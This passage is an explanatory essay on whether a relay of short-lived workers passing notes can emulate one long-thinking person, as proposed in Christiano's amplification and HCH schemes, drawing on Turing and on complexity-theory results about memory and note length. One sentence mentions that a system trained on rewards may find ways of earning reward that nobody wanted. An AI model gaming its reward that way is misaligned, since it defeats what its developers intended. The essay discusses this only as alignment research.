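# Emulating one long-thinking human by passing written notes between short episodes

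## What is the proposal, and what is it for?

Some proposals for safe and capable AI depend on a person, or a machine imitation of a person, who thinks for only a few minutes or a day at a time, but hard problems take people months or years. Defenders of these proposals would therefore split a long line of thought into short pieces and give each piece to a fresh thinker, who starts from the previous thinker's notes.

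Suppose the problem is how to spend $100,000 so that it does the most good. The first worker opens a document that contains only the question and has ten minutes to work on it. She lists four causes that look promising, notes that she ruled out a fifth because it already has more money than it can use, and suggests that somebody find out what it costs to deliver a malaria net. Then she leaves for good. The next worker, who has never heard of her or the question, reads the page, looks up the cost and adds it, crosses out one of the four causes, and leaves too. After 24 hours, 144 people have worked on the question in turn, none for more than ten minutes. A working year of 2,000 hours would take 12,000 such turns.

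In this arrangement, called a relay, each ten-minute turn is an episode, and the text that one worker leaves for the next is the note. The document is the workspace, which may grow until a worker can see only part of it. The relay is meant to stand in for a long thinker, one person who stays with the problem for weeks or years. A long thinker keeps her state, which is everything in her at a given moment that affects what she will think next. In the relay, the worker's state is discarded after every episode. A long thinker could easily write down some of her state, but she might not know she had other parts of it, such as a hunch or the feel of a dead end.

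### Why the episodes are short

The reason for dividing long thinking into short episodes linked by notes comes from machine learning, where developers can train a system to imitate people by showing it many examples of what people did. A thousand people who work an eight-hour day in ten-minute episodes produce 48,000 examples in that day. If each example were ten years of thought, the same people would produce only a thousand, and it would take them ten years. Nobody could collect enough month-long examples to train on either, so in one version of the plan the imitated people get a single day.

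The proposal's other attraction is safety, because an exact imitation of a decent person's day does what that person would have done. A system trained instead by rewarding it whenever its plans turn out well may find ways of earning the reward that nobody wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that many workers, each with only a day, could understand what they were jointly working out, but he still singled out exact imitation as the interesting idea in the plan. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind the plan (he posts online as paulfchristiano), agrees about exact imitation but thinks exactness is implausible, and he wants a smarter overseer to check what the imitators do.

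In Christiano's full scheme, iterated amplification, a group of imitators works together on a task that none could finish alone in the time allowed. Developers then train a new, faster model to match the group's output, and copies of that model become the workers in the next, more capable group. The group does not have to be efficient, since it only supplies a target for training. This helps the case for relays, which are wasteful because every worker spends part of a short episode finding out what the others did.

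### HCH and factored cognition

The best-known design built from such thinkers is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, paulfchristiano (2018) describes an imaginary man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, his copies do the same and he gets no answer, but he may make progress by answering what he can and splitting up the rest. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he conceded that it had plenty of problems. His definition leaves open how long each Hugh may think. Rafael Harth, commenting under the post, therefore treats HCH as a family of schemes, one for every choice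 of person and time limit. With a limit of one hour, each Hugh is a worker with one episode.

Whether this proposal could produce intelligent work depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small tasks and do each task without knowledge of the whole. The post *Factored Cognition* connects the hypothesis to machine learning by dividing the automation of deliberation into two jobs. The first is to make deliberation explicit enough for a learning system to copy, which means generating the right kind of training data. The second is to automate it. To make deliberation explicit, a person gets a workspace with a question and tries to make progress on that question. A relay depends on a weaker version of the hypothesis, because every worker can read the original question and so knows the purpose of the work. The workers know about earlier work only through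 what their predecessors wrote down.

### The simplest scheme

The relay appears under the name "iteration" in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Ought, a research organisation that has also tried a relay with real people, writes H for a human worker with 15 minutes and f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a problem x and may call H at most n times. The most basic procedure calls H once and returns the reply, which solves only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. Iteration calls H repeatedly, each time handing over the problem, the number of calls remaining and the previous partial answer. For three calls:

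f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula runs from the inside out. The innermost worker goes first and receives the problem, the number 2 and a placeholder, "init", because no partial answer exists yet. Her output goes to a second worker along with the problem and the number 1. His output goes to a third, who sees a 0 and knows that whatever she writes is final. In general, if a₀ is the placeholder, then

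aₖ = H(x, n − k, aₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n, and f(x, n) = aₙ.

The countdown lets a worker spend her whole episode on groundwork if she knows that forty calls remain, but she has to commit to an answer if none do. The partial answer she passes on can also be a plan, a list of failed attempts or a warning. For this reason, Ought considers iteration far more powerful than a single call, provided that a worker can read the old notes and write the new ones within the 15 minutes. Ought also lists iteration among the simple ideas that will not solve non-trivial problems on their own, so the bare formula is only a starting point for the full proposal.

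Ought's next scheme, recursion, produces a tree instead of a chain. A worker may give sub-questions to other workers, who may do the same, up to a global limit of n calls. Without the limit, the scheme is HCH. Ought uses the example of multiplying 351 × 5019. In a tree, one worker might ask one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, wait, and add the replies. Neither helper needs to know about the other or about the sum. In a relay, the first worker computes 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700 and writes beside it that the next steps are to compute 51 × 5019 and add the two results. The second worker writes down 255,969, and the third writes the sum, 1,761,669. The helpers in the tree can work at the same time, whereas each worker in the relay has to wait for the previous one.

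Trees of real people tend to contain relays anyway. A worker who has sent off her sub-questions must wait for the replies. If her clock keeps running, she uses up her 15 minutes doing nothing, and if it stops, she has longer to think than the rules allow. Ought prefers to stop the clock and switch workers, so that one worker acts up to the first sub-question, another up to the next, and so on. This destroys whatever state the earlier worker had built up. Ought calls that "probably acceptable" as long as workers can add notes to the workspace, and gives no further argument at that point.

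### "A human thinking for a long time"

The idea that many brief thinkers could match one patient one goes back largely to an earlier post of Christiano's, *implementing our considered judgment*. In it he imagines receiving a question Q and spending a few days on it with all his usual tools, including programs, experiments and conversation. He can also ask an oracle any other question Q′ and immediately learn his own considered judgment about it, meaning whatever he would have written down at the end of those few days if he had received Q′ instead of Q.

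The definition is circular, and Christiano formalizes it as a fixed point. Let J be the function that the oracle computes, and let R[J] be the function that his own answers define when he can consult J. Then J is his considered judgment if J = R[J], so that another round of reflection changes nothing. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one such J exists if its answers may be random, but it may not be sensible. Christiano raises the possibility of a virus-like answer that leads whoever reads it to repeat it in response to every question, though he thinks anything so extreme is unlikely.

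This definition contains a relay in which the questions serve as notes. Each question is a file of up to one gigabyte, so it can hold intermediate results and everything else the next copy of Christiano needs. To find the outcome of a very long computation C, Christiano advances it by one step to C′ and asks the oracle for the outcome of C′. The copy who receives that question does the same. Each copy has a few days and a gigabyte, compared with ten minutes and a page in the donors' relay.

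Nobody in this definition thinks for longer than a few days. Comparing HCH to one person thinking for a long time is an interpretation, and in a 2021 LessWrong discussion John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked where it had come from. He thought HCH looked like an infinite bureaucracy in which everyone thinks briefly, and he saw no reason to expect it to do anything like what one person does over years. Ajeya Cotra, whose post had started the discussion, answered with the example of house-hunting. Someone with enough time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and judge each on safety, price, walkability and so on. With many clones, they could instead have each clone judge one feature of one neighbourhood and have others combine the verdicts into a decision at the top. Wentworth replied that this assumed problems can be split into smaller parts. Cotra agreed that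 it did, at least for the problem she most needed to split, which was judging whether an AI's proposed action is any good.

House-hunting is a very favourable example, since the features of a neighbourhood are so easy to assess separately. The others in the discussion claimed less for the comparison. Rohin Shah, who had used it earlier in the thread, said that it did not need to be literally true. He regarded it mostly as an intuition pump for a different claim, that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert. Wentworth objected that the phrase suggests some structural equivalence to a human thinking for a long time, when there is none, and Shah agreed. A commenter called Raemon had understood the hope to be that a big chain of short thinkers would end up comparable to one human thinking for a long time. Christiano confirmed that this was what he had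 in mind if all went well, and said that nobody knew whether it would. He was also not sure that "a human thinking 10,000 years" had a clear meaning.

### Faithful emulation and equal performance

Saying that a chain of short episodes emulates one long-thinking human can mean either faithful emulation, where the chain thinks what that particular person would have thought, or equal performance, where it solves the problems she would have solved, by whatever route. Faithful emulation implies equal performance, but not the reverse. For example, a mathematician might spend three months getting used to a geometrical picture and then see the proof in an afternoon. A chain that proved the same theorem by working through nine hundred cases would equal her performance but reproduce almost none of her thinking.

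Both ideas appear in Ought's taxonomy. Sometimes the designer wants to return to a person's earlier state and ask her something else. People can't be restored from saved copies, so Ought gives the saved workspace to a different worker and relies on it to put the two in "roughly comparable mental states", which is a modest form of emulation. Elsewhere, Ought lets workers delete and overwrite text, so later workers see only the latest version, while a single person would have remembered them all. In this case, Ought is willing to stop treating the workers as a single person and ask each of them to make one good change to the page they receive.

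Christiano takes the same position when the objection is that no string of notes could reproduce a year of somebody's thinking. He replies that one decomposes the problem, not the task of emulating someone for a year. His boldest guess is also about performance. A commenter under the HCH post asked what a tree could achieve with one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels, which comes to about a billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers can also pass along references to material too long to read. Nobody in the exchange suggested that the workers would have to reproduce Einstein's thinking. Christiano said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was less optimistic too, on the grounds that a day is not enough even to become fluent in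 calculus.

Someone who wants a proof or a bridge design needs only equal performance. It is less clear that equal performance is enough for the job Christiano first gave HCH. If the question is what Hugh would want after a year of reflection, Hugh's own reflection determines the right answer, and we can't test an answer independently as we could test a bridge. A relay of Hughs could reason well at every step and still reach a conclusion that Hugh would not have reached. But Hugh himself might reach one view after a year of writing and another after a year of arguing with friends, so it would be odd to demand that the relay match him thought for thought.

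How much the notes must contain depends on whether the goal is equal performance or faithful emulation. For equal performance, the third worker in the multiplication relay needs only two products and an instruction to add them. The notes can leave out that the first worker was bored, started with 350 × 5019 and then abandoned it, or half noticed a shortcut, provided that the later workers can finish without these details. For faithful emulation, the notes must convey anything that would have changed the long thinker's next thought, which may well include the half-noticed shortcut.

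## Why might written notes carry any line of thought?

The case for written notes rests on a short argument about states of mind:

1. Thinking is a sequence of states. Each state arises from the one before it, together with whatever the thinker has just read, heard or seen.
2. A state affects the outcome only through what it leads to next.
3. Suppose that a worker can write a note that brings the next worker to a state with the same continuation. Then the relay loses nothing when the first worker's state disappears.
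4. The next worker can do the same at the end of her episode, and so can everyone after her. A relay of any length therefore ends up where the long thinker would have.

The first two steps are hard to deny, because a thinker's state means everything in her that affects what she will think next. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which supposes that a suitable short note exists, and that one worker can write it and another can read it within their episodes and still have time to think.

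In symbols, let C(s) be everything that a thinker would go on to conclude from the state s. Let m be the note she writes in that state, and let r(m) be the state of a fresh worker who has just read m. If a worker can take in at most L characters and an episode lasts for a time T, the premise is that

C(r(m)) = C(s), with length(m) ≤ L and reading time + writing time < T.

The two workers can be in quite different states of mind, so r(m) need not equal s, as long as the differences never change what follows. This makes the premise easier to satisfy than a requirement to copy a mind onto paper, but it must hold for every state that any worker in the relay reaches, including states the long thinker would never have been in. C covers every later thought for faithful emulation, but only the quality of the final answer for equal performance.

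### A case where the premise holds

The multiplication 351 × 5019 satisfies the premise easily. If four workers do it in smaller steps than before, the page grows like this:

| Worker | What the worker adds to the page |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 × 5,019 = 1,505,700. Still to do: 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add all three. |
| 2 | 50 × 5,019 = 250,950. Still to do: 1 × 5,019, then add all three. |
| 3 | 1 × 5,019 = 5,019. Still to do: add all three. |
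| 4 | 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669. Finished. |

Each line takes a few seconds to read. Once a worker knows which products are on the page and which are missing, school arithmetic determines the remaining steps. A person doing the sum alone would probably write down the same three products, because few people can hold them in their head while they add. Most of what she needs to continue is already on paper, so the relay loses little information.

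### Turing's forgetful computer

Turing (1936) made the same observation the basis of a general theory in *On Computable Numbers*. The "computer" in his argument is a person who calculates with pencil and paper. This person's next step depends on the symbols he is looking at and on his "state of mind". Turing assumed that he can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, and that he has only finitely many relevant states of mind, since if he had infinitely many, some would be so alike that he would confuse them. Turing did not think this second limit mattered much, because the person can write more symbols on the paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

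Later in the paper Turing replaced the state of mind with a more tangible counterpart, a written note. The person doing the computation can always stop, forget all about the work and come back to it, if he leaves "a note of instructions" explaining how to continue. Turing then imagined someone who never does more than one step at a sitting. Each note has to enable him to carry out one step and write the next note, so the note and the symbols on the paper together determine the state of the whole computation.

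This is effectively a relay in which one forgetful person replaces many workers and each episode is as short as possible. It works because the human computer follows a fixed set of rules, so his note only has to record where he has got to.

### Pointers and the universality argument

A relay that passes all its data from worker to worker soon runs out of room in its notes. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which fails at the start because the list is too long to show to the first worker. A pointer, which is a short label for data stored elsewhere in the workspace, solves this problem. A worker can open the pointer to see the data or pass it on unopened, so the note can stay short while the workspace grows. Someone summarising a book might see the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

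With pointers, the relay can compute anything that any computer can. The proof uses the Turing machine, the idealised device that Turing derived from his human computer. It has a tape divided into squares with one symbol each, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table determines what to write there, which way to move and which rule applies next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program written on their tape. Ought proposes that each worker carry out a single step of such a machine. The worker needs to see only the current square, pointers to the squares on either side, the table and a record of which rule is in force.

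A machine that adds one to a binary number shows how little each worker needs to understand. Its table has one working rule, "carry": if the square contains a 1, write 0, move left and keep carrying, and if it contains a 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop. Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The first worker finds a 1 in the last square, changes it to 0 and passes the job to the left. The second worker also finds a 1 and does the same. The third finds a 0, writes 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve, and none of the workers needed to know that the digits stood for a number.

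Opening a pointer also takes time. Turing pointed out that a reader can recognise a theorem with a small number at a glance, but for Theorem 157767733443477 he would have to compare the digits one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. A Turing machine avoids this problem by using links to neighbouring squares, but a relay that had to look up one old idea among millions would not avoid it so easily.

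### Why universality is too cheap

The universality argument is valid, but it would apply equally well to workers who knew nothing about the problem and could only match symbols against a table, so it doesn't show whether a relay of intelligent people would think well. It does show that a relay can carry out any method that somebody has written as a program. The donors with $100,000 have no such program for doing the most good. If a computer could simulate the long thinker's brain, a relay could run the simulation step by step and reproduce all her thoughts, but nobody has that program either, and the workers almost certainly couldn't write it in ten minutes.

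Even with the right program, the relay would be extremely slow. A computation of a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop finishes in seconds, would take about 28,500 years at one step per 15-minute episode. The workers would also follow the table without understanding what it computes, so their good intentions would have no influence on the result. When Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) how a sequence of one-day workers could make a hard mathematical invention, he explicitly excluded this method as an answer.

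The logician Kurt Gödel made a more basic objection to Turing's analysis in a 1972 note, arguing that the mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing". People come to understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they acquire new ones, so the number of distinguishable states of mind might grow without limit. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, answers that Gödel misread the argument, because Turing was describing someone who carries out a mechanical procedure, which should not enlarge that person's understanding.

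Sieg's answer defends Turing well, but it doesn't help the relay. The reason to let a person think for a year is that her understanding will grow, and Turing's note of instructions was never meant to carry that growth. The universality argument supplies only what Turing later called discipline, the ability to follow rules as a universal machine does. He wrote that intelligence needs both discipline and something further, which he called initiative.

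### Resuming after a break

People already use notes to resume a line of thought after a break. A programmer comes back from two weeks' holiday, reads the comments she left in her code and carries on. A novelist stops each night and resumes the next morning from an outline. If people can continue a line of thought after these interruptions, perhaps they could also do so when interrupted every ten minutes.

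However, the programmer and the novelist also keep their memory. A comment such as "sort out the date problem first" may remind the programmer who wrote it of a whole afternoon's work, but mean almost nothing to a stranger. Each reader in a relay is like that stranger, and has to learn from the note what the writer already knew. The everyday argument therefore shows only that people can resume a line of thought after a pause if they keep their memory, which is much less than the relay needs.

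Handovers between different people are a fairer comparison. Sieg quotes a passage in which Turing describes the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole, because each person makes only a few discoveries and passes them on. Science looks like a very long relay in this respect, but Turing's researcher first spends twenty years absorbing techniques from other people, and only then perhaps does "a little research of his own". Nobody in a relay of ten-minute turns gets comparable preparation after the work has begun.

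### Treating the page as the worker

Ought applies the premise as a working rule. When it swaps workers, it accepts the loss of internal state and treats two people looking at the same workspace as the same worker in the same state. The rule is safe in the multiplication, where any two competent people will do the same thing next. It is riskier in the donors' relay, where a worker who has just spent nine minutes reading about one charity may have begun to distrust its figures without being able to explain why, while her successor sees the same page and trusts them.

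Ought states what must be true for this not to matter, in its discussion of a command that lets workers inspect the whole record of a computation. Reading the record can to some extent replace asking the people who did the work, as long as the internal states they built up are unimportant compared with what they wrote. This condition is also the premise of step 3, and Ought gives no evidence that it holds.

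The condition matters more when workers can overwrite the workspace, which Ought concedes makes the process even less like a single thinker. In one version Ought describes, the workspace consists of named registers, and a new result replaces whatever was in its register. The multiplication could be done this way with one running total. The second worker would replace 1,505,700 with 1,756,650, and the third would replace that with 1,761,669. The page stays tiny, and the answer is the same as long as each note includes what remains to be added, although the later workers never see how the total has grown.

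The donors would need the history sooner. If the second worker deletes a cause instead of crossing it out, the fiftieth may propose it again, and the fifty-first may spend his ten minutes working out again why it was a bad idea. Keeping every version prevents this, but the record soon becomes too long to read in one episode.

### States too wide to write down

A commenter on Eliezer's post raised a sharper objection, arguing that many search processes have a "wide" state. Someone looking for the best solution to a problem keeps in mind where she is, where she has been, and her earlier judgments about where to go next. Sometimes this compresses well, but when it doesn't, there may be too much to hand to a successor.

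The commenter's example of a state that compresses comes from the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best plan under a set of limits. Suppose a bakery earns $3 on a loaf and $2 on a cake, can bake four items in all, and has flour for at most three loaves. The method keeps its state in a table of numbers called the tableau, which here has three rows and five columns. The first worker starts from a plan to bake nothing and updates the tableau to a plan with three loaves, which earns $9. The second adds one cake, for $11. The third sees from the bottom row that no change would earn more, and stops. Each worker needs only the fifteen numbers in the tableau they inherit, and the tableau would be no bigger after a thousand steps.

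The commenter suspected that states compress this well mainly when people already understand the whole procedure. Nobody would be very worried about safety in those cases. The proposal is for creative science and engineering, where the important state may be large.

Searching ahead in a game such as Go shows what can go wrong. One worker can examine a possible move, ask others to examine the replies, and pass a verdict back up the tree. This works if the branches are independent. But a player who discovers in one branch that a group of stones is weaker than it looked will reconsider every other branch that relies on that group. The workers in those branches won't learn of the discovery unless there are links across the tree as well as up and down. The Go program AlphaGo doesn't need such links because its trained intuition does not change during a game, so every worker could have the same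 copy. The commenter imagined an improved program that refined its intuition during a game, and argued that separate short-lived workers could not reproduce that program without links across the tree.

In a relay, the equivalent of these links is a note containing everything learned from the search so far. The commenter could easily imagine a scientist who needs a whole week to digest the earlier work and vanishes before adding anything, followed by another who does the same.

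### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought the links across the tree affected only efficiency, because a worker who needs what another branch has learned can have other workers repeat that entire branch and report back. He did not mind the waste, since developers never run more than a small part of the whole structure at once. Similarly, he thought a brute-force search could replace flashes of creative insight, perhaps by sampling ideas that people might propose, if the workers can reliably tell a good idea from a bad one. When the commenter pointed out that some problems have no obvious list of solutions to search, Christiano answered that one could pick at random.

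These answers concern only equal performance, since someone who finds an idea by random search has not followed the long thinker's route to it. The answers also suit a tree with trained models in most of the positions better than a relay of real people, who would have to work through every repetition.

Christiano's direct answer to the wide-state objection is that many workers can hold the state between them. Suppose a scientist believes that the world is the only thing that satisfies two conditions, A and B. One worker can be responsible for A and another for B, and others can refer to "whatever satisfies both" without having either condition in mind. He called it an open question whether this works in general.

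The difficulty is in bringing the right observations together. A long thinker who has collected 1,000 observations might make a discovery by noticing that two of them can't both be right. Reading the 700th may simply remind her of the 12th. A relay can keep all 1,000 in the workspace and still lose her sense of which ones are related. If each worker has time to compare only two, there are 499,500 pairs to check, which would take about 42 working years at ten minutes a pair. If the discovery depends on three observations at once, checking every set of three at the same rate would take nearly 14,000 working years. A good index would save most of this work, but whoever compiles it has to guess which features of an observation will matter later.

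Christiano also argued that workers can pass on anything that people can formalise. Yudkowsky had once offered calculus as an example of understanding that short-lived workers could not share. Christiano replied that formal statements are easy to distribute, and that intuition reaches the same conclusions as formal reasoning, only faster. He is right about using existing results. A worker who has never studied calculus can read that the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹ and write down 3x² as the derivative of x³.

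The argument is less convincing for finding new results. A formal system determines which steps are allowed, but not which one is worth taking. If a proof has twenty steps and there are ten allowed moves at each, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. A mathematician with a feel for the subject might try five. Working through them all could take longer than the age of the universe, so intuition may do far more than save time. The workers will have some intuition of their own, but not what the long thinker has developed over months on this problem. She also can't hand on an idea in formal notes until she has formalised it.

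In the same exchange Christiano asked for specific kinds of state that can't be compressed, and whether modern science contains any understanding that many short-lived people could not hold between them. Earlier in the discussion he had described the nearest thing to an example, crediting the argument to Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment. A person may have learned a task in such a way that the method is stored in the connections of her brain, and she can use it only by looking at the kind of material she learned it from. Workers who each see a tiny fragment of the problem can't use that skill, even if they are copies of her. Christiano accepted this and said the workers would have to rebuild the ability from scratch, and would also need any facts about the world that it depended on.

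He did not think this ruled out the approach, because he cares about whether people without the skill would eventually reach the same conclusions. Suppose a doctor spends a year learning to spot a rare disease on X-rays. A relay could store the ten thousand images she studied, each with its diagnosis, and have workers compare a new image with them one at a time. That would preserve all her evidence, but the workers might still miss what she sees at once.

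## How short can the notes be in principle?

Computer scientists have proved exact results about a simplified version of the question of how much a worker must pass on, which is hard to settle with examples of scientists and doctors. A computer with very little memory is like a relay with short notes, because it can run for a long time but can carry only what fits in its memory from one step to the next. The length of the note corresponds to the computer's memory, and the number of episodes corresponds to its running time. A bit records one yes/no choice, so a note of m bits can take 2ᵐ different forms. A typed page of 2,000 characters is 16,000 bits at the usual eight bits per character.

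### When a relay must repeat itself

Suppose that every worker is an exact copy of one person, begins in the same state, and sees only the task x and the last note. If chance plays no part, the note she reads fixes the note she writes:

aₖ = W(x, aₖ₋₁),

where aₖ is the kth note and W stands for everything that happens in an episode. Only 2ᵐ different notes exist. If the relay is still going after 2ᵐ episodes, the next note must be the same as an earlier one, and from then on everything repeats. For example, if note 50 is identical to note 20, worker 51 does exactly what worker 21 did, and the relay goes round the same thirty episodes forever. A relay of this kind therefore finishes within 2ᵐ episodes or never.

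This limit is very high. A working year has 12,000 ten-minute episodes, and a 14-bit note, which is shorter than two typed characters, can take 16,384 forms. For a full page, the limit has more than 4,800 digits. A relay of copies can still get stuck much sooner if each worker proposes an idea that her predecessor rejected but forgot to mention. Workers who differ from one another, or who look up something new, may break out of this loop.

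An episode counter also prevents loops. In Ought's formula for iteration, each worker learns how many calls remain, so two workers with identical notes can still act differently. But the counter is itself extra memory. Counting to 12,000 takes 14 bits, which raises the limit from 2ᵐ to 2ᵐ⁺¹⁴. A workspace of S bits that workers can rewrite raises the limit to 2ᵐ⁺ˢ, which is why the Turing-machine relay can work with tiny notes and a long tape. A workspace that workers can read but not change leaves the limit at 2ᵐ, although being able to reread it is very valuable.

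### Counting votes

Suppose 1,001 people have voted yes or no, and each worker sees one ballot before it is destroyed. To find out which side won, the workers can pass on a running count of the yes votes. The count is between 0 and 1,001, so it fits in a 10-bit note, which can represent 1,024 numbers. (They could save one bit by stopping at 501, when yes has already won.) The workers can safely discard about 99% of the information on the ballots because they know from the start that only the total matters. If each worker could count 100 ballots, the relay would finish in 11 episodes instead of 1,001, but the note would still need 10 bits.

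If the ballots stay on file, the workers can use an even shorter note. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that five possible messages, or less than two and a half bits, are enough however many people vote. Three years earlier, Borodin and three colleagues had conjectured that no fixed number of messages would be enough unless the relay became exponentially long. Barrington illustrated the intuition behind their conjecture with a chimpanzee who knows a few symbols, sees one black or white square at a time, and follows a long list of instructions such as "if the state is a and input is black change the state to b". Since the chimpanzee can't count, it seems that it could tell whether most of the squares are black only by checking every possible pattern.

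His proof depends on an odd way of working out "and". Number the messages 1 to 5, and suppose that four workers have to find out whether two facts, x and y, are both true. Workers 1 and 3 look up x, and workers 2 and 4 look up y. A worker who finds that her fact is false copies the message unchanged. A worker who finds that it is true replaces the message according to her row in this table:

| Message received | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
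|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 writes, if x is true | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Worker 2 writes, if y is true | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Worker 3 writes, if x is true | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Worker 4 writes, if y is true | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Worker 3's row undoes worker 1's, and worker 4's undoes worker 2's. If the first worker receives message 1, the relay goes like this:

| Facts | After worker 1 | After worker 2 | After worker 3 | After worker 4 |
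|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x true | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only y true | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

When only one fact is true, its two changes cancel out and the relay ends on 1. When both are true, the changes for x and y interfere with each other, so they don't cancel out and the relay ends on 3. Mathematicians call this pattern of doing A, doing B, undoing A and undoing B a commutator.

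This is more elaborate than two facts require, since worker 1 could just have written "x is true". The method becomes useful when x and y are themselves the results of long relays. With ordinary notes, workers must carry the result for x while they work on y, and each further layer of the problem adds roughly another bit. Barrington's relay uses the same five messages both to carry the result for x and to work on y. Checking whether four facts are all true means replacing each of the four workers with a relay of four, so it takes 16 episodes and the workers look up each fact four times.

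"Not" needs no extra episodes, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not", so the method can answer any question that a circuit of these operations can. A circuit with d layers becomes a relay of up to 4ᵈ episodes, which is practical only if d is small. Circuits with few layers can count votes and multiply long numbers, so a relay with five possible messages could also work out each binary digit of 351 × 5,019.

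The number of episodes quadruples with each layer of the circuit. A circuit that combines two inputs at a time needs at least 10 layers to take account of 1,001 votes, which means 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, episodes. At ten minutes each, they would take about 20 years without a break, compared with one week for the relay that keeps a count. Circuits for counting need more than 10 layers, so the actual figure would be higher. *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (Cai and Lipton, 1994) reduced the number of episodes needed for evenly branching formulas. For a formula of size 1,024, it falls from about a million to roughly 280,000.

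Counting only the five messages also leaves out each worker's place in a list of a million instructions, which she has to know because the relay would otherwise repeat itself within five episodes. Recording that place takes 20 bits, so Barrington's relay depends on more than 22 bits in total. The relay that keeps a count needs only about 20, even if its workers also have to record which ballot comes next. Barrington's workers tell one another less because the list of instructions is so long, and somebody who already knows how to solve the problem has to write that list.

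### Trading memory for time

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) applies to a much wider range of computations. It proves that any computation of t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done with only about √(t log t) bits of memory. The best bound for the previous 50 years was t/log t. For a billion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is 33 million bits and the new one is about 173,000, which would fit on eleven typed pages.

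The method first cuts the computation into blocks, in this example about 5,800 of 173,000 steps each. Computing the last block requires the results of only a few earlier blocks, the ones that last changed the stretches of tape it uses. Each of those depends on a few others, and so on back to the start. These dependencies form a tree, and the same early block may appear in it a great many times.

Williams evaluated the tree with a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which reuses the same b bits at every level. Going down one branch at a time and keeping a separate b-bit result for each of the t/b levels would take about t bits, which saves nothing. The Cook-Mertz method scrambles the intermediate results but still produces the correct result at the top of the tree. It also needs about (t/b) log b bits to record the computer's position in the tree. Choosing b to be about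 √(t log t) makes this roughly equal to b.

All this recomputing is slow. Evaluating even one block of b steps in the form the method requires takes time that grows exponentially with b. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a block of 173,000 steps would take 2¹⁷³⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with about 52,000 digits. Williams leaves open whether a compromise could use a little more memory and much less time.

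The theorem is also restricted to machines that move along a tape one square at a time. Williams does not know how to extend it to machines that can jump to any place in memory, unless someone can work out in advance which place they will use at each step. A person jumps in this way when something she reads reminds her of a conversation from three weeks ago, and nobody could have listed her jumps beforehand.

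The two results still give us reason to treat the feeling that a long line of thought must need a long note as weak evidence, at least when the source material stays on file and time is unlimited. Borodin and his colleagues were specialists and guessed wrong about counting, and according to Williams, people commonly believed for decades that no saving as large as his was possible.

### When nobody knows yet what will matter

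Now suppose the first worker reads 1,000 unrelated yes/no facts about a charity, writes a note and leaves, taking the file with her. The second worker then learns which fact the decision depends on. Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem.

If the second worker must always be right, the note needs 1,000 bits. With 999 bits there are fewer notes than possible sets of facts, so two different sets must lead to the same note. The two sets differ in at least one fact, and if the decision depends on that fact, the second worker will be wrong for one of them.

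Allowing some mistakes shortens the note less than one might expect. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues worked out the minimum length in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*. Suppose each fact is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the second worker is missing 1,000 bits before reading the note. A note of m bits can supply at most m of them, leaving at least 1,000 − m missing.

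Suppose also that the note lets her answer a question about any single fact and be right with probability p. The information she still lacks about that fact is then at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 this is 0.469 bits, or 469 bits for all 1,000 facts together. So 1,000 − m can be at most 469, and m must be at least 531. In general, n facts need a note of at least (1 − H(p))n bits. For 1,000 facts, the minimum is 29 bits at 60% reliability, 189 at 75% and 919 at 99%.

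A simple way to reach 90% is to record 800 of the facts, chosen at random, and guess the other 200, getting about half of them right. Ambainis and colleagues also describe a code that needs only about 600 bits. The two workers agree beforehand on a list of model answer sheets, chosen so that every possible set of facts differs from at least one model in at most about 100 places. The first worker then mainly has to write down which model is closest. But the list would have more than 2⁵³¹ entries, so no person could use it. Nayak proved in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* that the minimum length stays the same even if the note is made of quantum particles, and even if the reader already knows all the facts that come after the one in question.

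In ordinary text, 531 bits is only 66 characters, so 1,000 facts take little space. But the note has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. At 90% reliability, a full page can cover at most about 30,000 facts, even with a perfect code instead of English sentences.

### Learning a rule from examples that pass by

In the INDEX problem, the first worker doesn't know what the next worker will need. Ran Raz found a task that requires long notes even though every worker knows the goal and a good method from the start.

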